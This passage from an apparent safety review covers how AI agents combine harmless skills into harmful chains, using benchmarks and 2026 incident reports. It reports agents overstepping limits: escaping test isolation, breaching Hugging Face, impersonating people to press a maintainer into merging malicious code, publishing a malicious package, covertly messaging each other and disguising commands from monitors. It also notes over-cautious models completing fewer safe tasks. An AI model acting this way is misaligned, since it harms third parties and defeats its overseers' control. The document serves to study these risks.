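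The share is high partly because a few abilities are common. About 70% of the packages can send data over a network and 46% can read files, and seven of the ten patterns involve sending data. When Wang and colleagues removed the scanner's test for network access, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%. The measurement therefore mostly counts pairs in which one package can send data and the other can read something private.

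The dangerous pairs also fall into a few kinds. Eight abilities allow 256 combinations, and only 77 contain none of the forbidden patterns, so the scanner must assign many of the 651 packages the same combination. Learned skills are much more varied, and most may have no equivalent of network access, which makes a package dangerous alongside many others. There is no reason to expect 4% of the pairs in the Skill-Mix list, such as metaphor and red herring, to be dangerous.

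### Willingness to act

A dangerous pair of packages does no harm until an agent uses it. Wang and colleagues asked three models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in all nine attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The task has two simple steps, so the difference almost certainly reflects the models' willingness rather than their ability.

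Their control, which varied only the packages, used six models from other companies.

| Packages available | Models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 attempts |
| Two unrelated packages | 12 of 18 |
| One package from the flagged pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Models were no more likely to comply with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair. Poor composition provided no visible protection here, because the models that were willing to do the task were also able to do it.

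However, the control could not show whether packages make a harmful act possible. The six models only wrote answers, without tools, and the Claude models already had a command line that could perform both steps. A package would matter more if it were the agent's only way to reach the network. The request for the harmful act was also explicit, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that arrives at a dangerous combination during ordinary work.

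Willingness also depends on how a request is presented. In earlier trials that described pairs of abilities in the abstract, Sonnet 4.6 attempted the forbidden action 10 times out of 27, more often than Haiku 4.5. With real packages, Sonnet 4.6 made no attempts in 80 trials. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's willingness in one setting will be the same in others.

Harmless packages can sometimes make a model more willing to act on harmful requests. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models harmful requests, with and without packages written for legitimate tasks. The models took at least one unsafe action in 43.1% of runs without packages and in 53.4% of runs with packages matched to the request. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a mobile phone. When given general instructions for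 such tasks, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and turned the microwave on.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' control, but the packages' relevance to the task probably explains the difference. When Zhang and colleagues supplied packages at random, the rate was 43.4%, almost the same as without packages. The packages in Wang and colleagues' control included tools for notes and calendars, which contain no instructions for the requested task. Removing the step-by-step procedures from the matched packages lowered one model's rate of unsafe runs by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the test. A program that checked each action before the agent carried it out lowered that model's rate by 24 to 46 points.

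Other agents recognise a danger but go ahead because the user asked them to. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen and focus on where to click next rather than whether to act at all. Smaller models in that study looked safer only because they were less capable, so making them more capable would remove that protection unless they also became more cautious.

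### When a model misses what the steps add up to

Poor composition can also create danger. A model needs composition both to carry out a chain of steps and to notice when harmless steps add up to something harmful. A model that can carry out the steps without noticing this may cause harm that nobody intended.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, created SCR-Bench to test agents with packages that are harmless separately. One part has 150 cases, each pairing a package that only finds things, such as files or devices, with one that can act on them. A run counts as harmful only if the agent acts on a target it found with the first package and so changes something in a simulated environment.

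Averaged over nine models, the harm rate was 0% with only the finding package, 1.4% with only the acting package and 33.6% with both. The near-zero rates are expected because harm by this definition requires both finding a target and acting on it. Telling agents to use both packages raised the rate only slightly, to 35.9%, so they usually worked out for themselves that they could combine the two.

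The rates behind this average differed widely between models. When models were free to combine the packages as they chose, Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm, while DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, and the older GPT-5.4 in 4.4%. The models with high rates could clearly connect the steps, but the test does not show whether they failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and continued.

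Another part of SCR-Bench tests whether approval from one package makes an agent trust another. The agent can choose to install a harmful package, either with no review or after a security-review package has endorsed it.

| Model | Harmful installations without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% |
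| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 1.1% | 83.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model with the finding and acting packages but one of the two worst here, so resistance to one kind of combination does not carry over to another. These results are weaker evidence about composition, though, because a security tool that endorses a harmful package is itself faulty. An agent that follows its advice may be too trusting without being bad at combining facts.

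In the third part, agents had to approve or reject risky requests. They approved 15.7% on average when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when another package had also given a strongly favourable assessment. The task description alone, without a second package, produced the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%. In a subset of 52 cases, Xie and colleagues also tested a package that reported only plain findings. Agents then approved 18.4% of requests, close to the 14.6% they approved with unrelated text in the same cases. Wording that sounded like approval seems to have mattered more than the presence of a second package.

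*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents combine facts. In one of its 600 scenarios, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. Her client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and a different page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Neither page is alarming on its own, so the agent has to combine the two facts to see the danger.

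General-purpose models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without written reasoning and in 18% to 52% with it. When the user stated the danger in one extra sentence, the rate of harmful bookings fell to between 1% and 22%. The models therefore had the necessary safety knowledge but often didn't use it when the facts were on separate pages, even though they opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs.

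Weakness at combining facts explains only some of these failures. According to Zhou and colleagues, agents without written reasoning usually did not connect the facts. Agents with written reasoning often connected them but confirmed the booking anyway. One DeepSeek model had written down the conflict in more than 80% of its harmful runs. Improving a model's ability to combine facts would prevent only the failures in which it missed the conflict.

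Models from Anthropic and OpenAI made a harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but some were safe partly because they completed fewer tasks. In three of the five set-ups, the models completed only 24% to 66% of matching tasks in which the booking was safe. GPT-6.1-sol with low reasoning effort did best overall, with 3.6% harmful bookings and 84% of the safe tasks completed, so a model can rarely cause accidental harm and still do most of the work.

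Programming agents must also combine a request with facts found elsewhere. Resetting a database is routine during development but can be disastrous on the live system, and a configuration file may contain the only sign of which one the agent is using. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 programming tasks, some with hidden warnings like this. Even the best model did something harmful in more than 54% of runs. That figure includes tasks with planted malicious instructions, so missed warnings account for only part of it.

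If models never learned to combine facts reliably, fewer people could use them for long and difficult attacks, but accidents like these would continue. If models do improve, such accidents should become rarer while deliberate misuse becomes easier.

### Partial failures that still do damage

Counting only completed chains can miss harm that happens along the way. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of Qwen3-30B on the same harmful requests with and without packages. Of 151 runs that were safe without packages, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent took a harmful action but never achieved the harmful goal, so a count of achieved goals alone would have left them out.

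Long tasks may also make errors less predictable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each. They distinguished systematic error, where a model makes the same mistake every time, from *incoherent* error, where its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The incoherent share of total error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

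Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An agent that behaves unpredictably is unlikely to complete a long attack, but it may still delete the wrong file.

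Incoherent errors can make up a larger share of all errors even as they become less frequent. Suppose one model fails 40% of the time and half of its errors are incoherent, while a better model fails 10% of the time and 80% of its errors are incoherent. The rate of incoherent failures drops from 20% to 8%. The study used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and mostly measured wrong answers and failed software tests, not damage.

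Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as expected, but Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical when actions have lasting effects. Voting kept the million-step Tower of Hanoi solution free of mistakes because a wrong vote did not move any disks, but voting cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent.

Longer tasks are less likely to succeed and more likely to cause an accident because each step adds another chance of error. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing damage, a task of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance of at least one accident, and a task of 500 steps has a 39% chance. If developers halve the rate per step and users respond by giving agents tasks twice as long, the chance of an accident per task stays about the same, although the agents do more work per accident.

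### What pairs leave open about larger sets

Wang and colleagues studied only pairs of packages, and their ten patterns could not have revealed a danger that requires three packages. Seven of the patterns combine two abilities. The other three combine three abilities, but each contains one of the two-ability patterns. If a set of safe packages matches any pattern, two of those packages together must therefore already match one. The study thus doesn't show how common three-package dangers are.

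The number of parts in a dangerous combination also depends on how the danger is defined. Wang and colleagues treat access to private data and a way to send it out as a forbidden pair. The programmer Simon Willison includes a third part, exposure to untrusted content that could contain an attacker's instructions. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers that offer tools to agents and found that 370 had at least one tool that could provide one part of such a three-part attack. Only two servers had all three parts, but an agent can combine tools from different servers.

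When a rule has three inputs, all three pairs can be safe while the full set is not, so checking every pair is not enough. *Capability Safety as Datalog* proves that any correct check must look at every input of a rule. A computer can do this easily once someone has written the rules, because one calculation over everything an agent has installed covers rules of any size. Knowing which rules to write is difficult, especially for learned skills.

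Xie and colleagues offer a formula for how risk grows with longer combinations. If there are N possible paths through the packages and each has an average risk r, the chance that at least one leads to harm is

**1 − (1 − r)^N**

An agent with 10 packages has 720 sequences of three different packages and 5,040 sequences of four. If r, the risk per sequence, were 0.01% in both cases, the overall risk would rise from about 7% to about 40%. Xie and colleagues present this as a rough approximation. It probably overstates the growth, because r includes the chance that the agent follows a particular sequence, and that chance shrinks as the number of sequences grows, as does the attempt factor a in the simple count.

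For someone searching deliberately, the important factor is how quickly the danger share falls as combinations get larger. The 651 safe packages form 45.8 million sets of three, 216 times the number of pairs. If the danger share falls less than 216-fold from pairs to sets of three, there will be more dangerous sets of three than dangerous pairs. A 216-fold fall from 4.05% would bring the share to about 0.019%. An auditor would then have to examine about 5,300 random sets of three to expect to find one that is dangerous, while Wang and colleagues' auditor examined 200 matches. A scanner could narrow the search, but only for dangers its rules already cover.

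## Case reports of combinations found in use or after release

A dangerous combination that no scanner's rules cover may go unnoticed until a model carries it out, sometimes after the developer has released the model. Case reports from real systems include combinations that nobody had foreseen and cases where a model used, without permission, an ability its developer already knew about.

### An ability hidden in a released model

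One of the best-known early cases was harmless. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic word problems to a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already released. Asked for the answer directly, the model solved 17.7% of the multi-step problems in MultiArith. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder collection whose problems take two to eight steps, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

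The researchers had not changed the model, which could already read a problem, choose an operation and do a short sum. The added sentence led it to write out the intermediate results that connect these skills. Unrelated phrases in the same place did not help, and smaller models gained little. A developer who tested the model only with direct questions would have concluded that it was bad at combining steps, when much of the weakness came from the prompts.

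Park, Okawa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), observed a similar gap between having an ability and showing it in a model that was still learning. They trained an image generator on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and during training they asked it for a small blue circle. For part of that time, it produced something close to a picture it had already seen when prompted normally, but drew the small blue circle when the researchers changed its internal representations directly. The model could therefore combine size and colour well before it did so in response to an ordinary prompt.

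This is weak evidence about language models. The pictures were 32 pixels wide and mostly showed simple shapes, and Park, Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to larger models. Ordinary prompts also began to work after more training, so this kind of hidden ability would matter after release mainly if the developer had stopped training early.

### Five steps through a cloud platform

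Models found the five-step weakness in AISI's own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search of a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

The five steps were independent, and together they let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. The institute's engineers called the path "comprehensible but unintuitive". An agent working alone found the weakness, and so did a model working with a security researcher who approved each action. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The search harmed no one and the engineers fixed the weakness, but the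 same problem had gone unnoticed in the live platform.

A simpler method, in which models only read the platform's source code, did worse. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers judged many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit. In some cases the model had not checked for code elsewhere that already prevented the problem. The models therefore failed to combine facts in the same project in which they combined five steps into an attack. An agent inside the running system could try a step and see whether it worked, which probably explains much of the difference.

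The attack was also hard to notice. AISI's basic monitoring system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while its more advanced system identified some of it as abnormal.

### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

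| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The agent combined programming, research, impersonation and persuasion, though no person or scaffold directed it to. AISI does not say how many steps this took, but the unsanctioned behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. It ended when the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

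The maintainer refused the change, so the agent never completed the chain. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which also limited the damage. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

The agent carried out the steps that depended on composition, and a person blocked the one that didn't, so poor composition does not explain this outcome. In a similar case, nobody blocked that step. Anthropic (2026) reports that during one of its own evaluations, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

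### Hundreds of agents working together

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the test in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to get past the isolation controls on 8 July. They combined login details they found exposed online with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several.

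An internal OpenAI research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did the rest. Nobody has published a count of the steps. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, but many were repeated actions or parallel attempts, so k was much smaller.

The agents did the combining collectively. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they discovered that they could leave each other messages in the service they used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents reached milestones that they could not have reached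 alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

These agents had in effect built their own scaffold. They passed results to each other in messages, and the attempt continued when one of them failed, so tests that give one agent one task would have underestimated what they could do.

The agents' mistakes did not protect anyone either. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, whereas METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

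Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, 12 days after they first reached the internet. Agents had already started leaving each other messages in May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

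The agents did limited harm. They copied four private code repositories, took credentials and some private data, and used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Some chains stopped partway. In one, an agent replaced a trusted file on OpenAI's systems with a version it controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran the replacement. The last step depended on something outside the agent's control, as it did with the refused code change.

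### New combinations and known abilities

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without disobeying its operators, and vice versa. A case report may therefore reveal a new ability, a new willingness to use an existing one, or both.

Kojima and colleagues' result is the clearest example of harmless skills producing an ability that nobody had seen in that model, but the ability was also harmless. The cloud case is the best example of a new and dangerous path, though the agents had permission to look for it. Only the path was new, because tests on cyber ranges had already shown that models could carry out long attacks. AISI did not describe the five steps, so outsiders cannot tell whether each would have been harmless alone.

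The incident in AISI's testing mostly shows known abilities used without permission, since the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could attack a network. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated replay of the scenario, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence about the model's willingness to attack rather than its ability. The combination of skills was less familiar. Creating an account, reading about a project and writing a persuasive message are ordinary tasks, but AISI had never before seen an agent direct such manipulation at real people. However, the combination also included malicious code, which is not harmless on its own.

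The attack on Hugging Face also relied mainly on abilities that the developer was deliberately measuring. The first message board is closer to the kind of danger that Spera's theorem describes. OpenAI had given every agent the same login for installing software, and in May the agents used it to leave messages without exploiting a security flaw. Each agent's permission looked harmless, but together the permissions let agents share what they learned about getting past the controls. Inspecting one agent at a time would have missed this.

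These cases rule out the strongest version of the compositional limit, that models cannot join many dependent steps in a real system at all. But none of them shows a released model with its normal safeguards combining skills that all seemed harmless and causing serious damage in ordinary use, which is the danger a developer would find hardest to anticipate. The three main cases from 2026 all come from security tests, and the developers' usual protections were off in the two incidents.

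### Missing denominators and unseen failures

Case reports show how many times something happened, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times it could have happened. AISI reports 122 runs, so its 10 cases give a rate of 8%. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside this evaluation.

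The measured rate of incidents can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which revealed no others as serious, for a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,000 times lower, mainly because the model had little opportunity to attack anything in most of the added transcripts.

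The incidents are also hard to count. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700 cases of an agent behaving badly. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most never found the message board, and those that did influenced each other. Neither count gives the probability that a single agent would start such an attack.

Failed attempts are especially likely to go unrecorded. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried to break through the software service to reach the internet and failed. OpenAI's report includes that attempt because investigators were tracing how a later one succeeded. Without that success, the earlier attempt might never have been made public.

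Case reports can make models look much better at completing dangerous chains than they are when people notice successes more often than failures. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous chains and complete 50, a true success rate of 5%. If people notice 80% of the completed chains but only 2% of the failures, they will record 40 successes and 19 failures, a success rate of 68%. Case reports therefore cannot provide s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

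Some successes also go unnoticed. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. After its own incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even complete transcripts may be misleading. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Anthropic and AISI both searched more of their old records after these incidents, so a rise in reports could reflect closer searching rather than more frequent misbehaviour.

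Researchers can get closer to a rate by recreating a case as an experiment with a known number of attempts. In a simulation based on its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In separate simulations, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models. These figures measure willingness in one kind of scenario. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates in a real network could be quite different.
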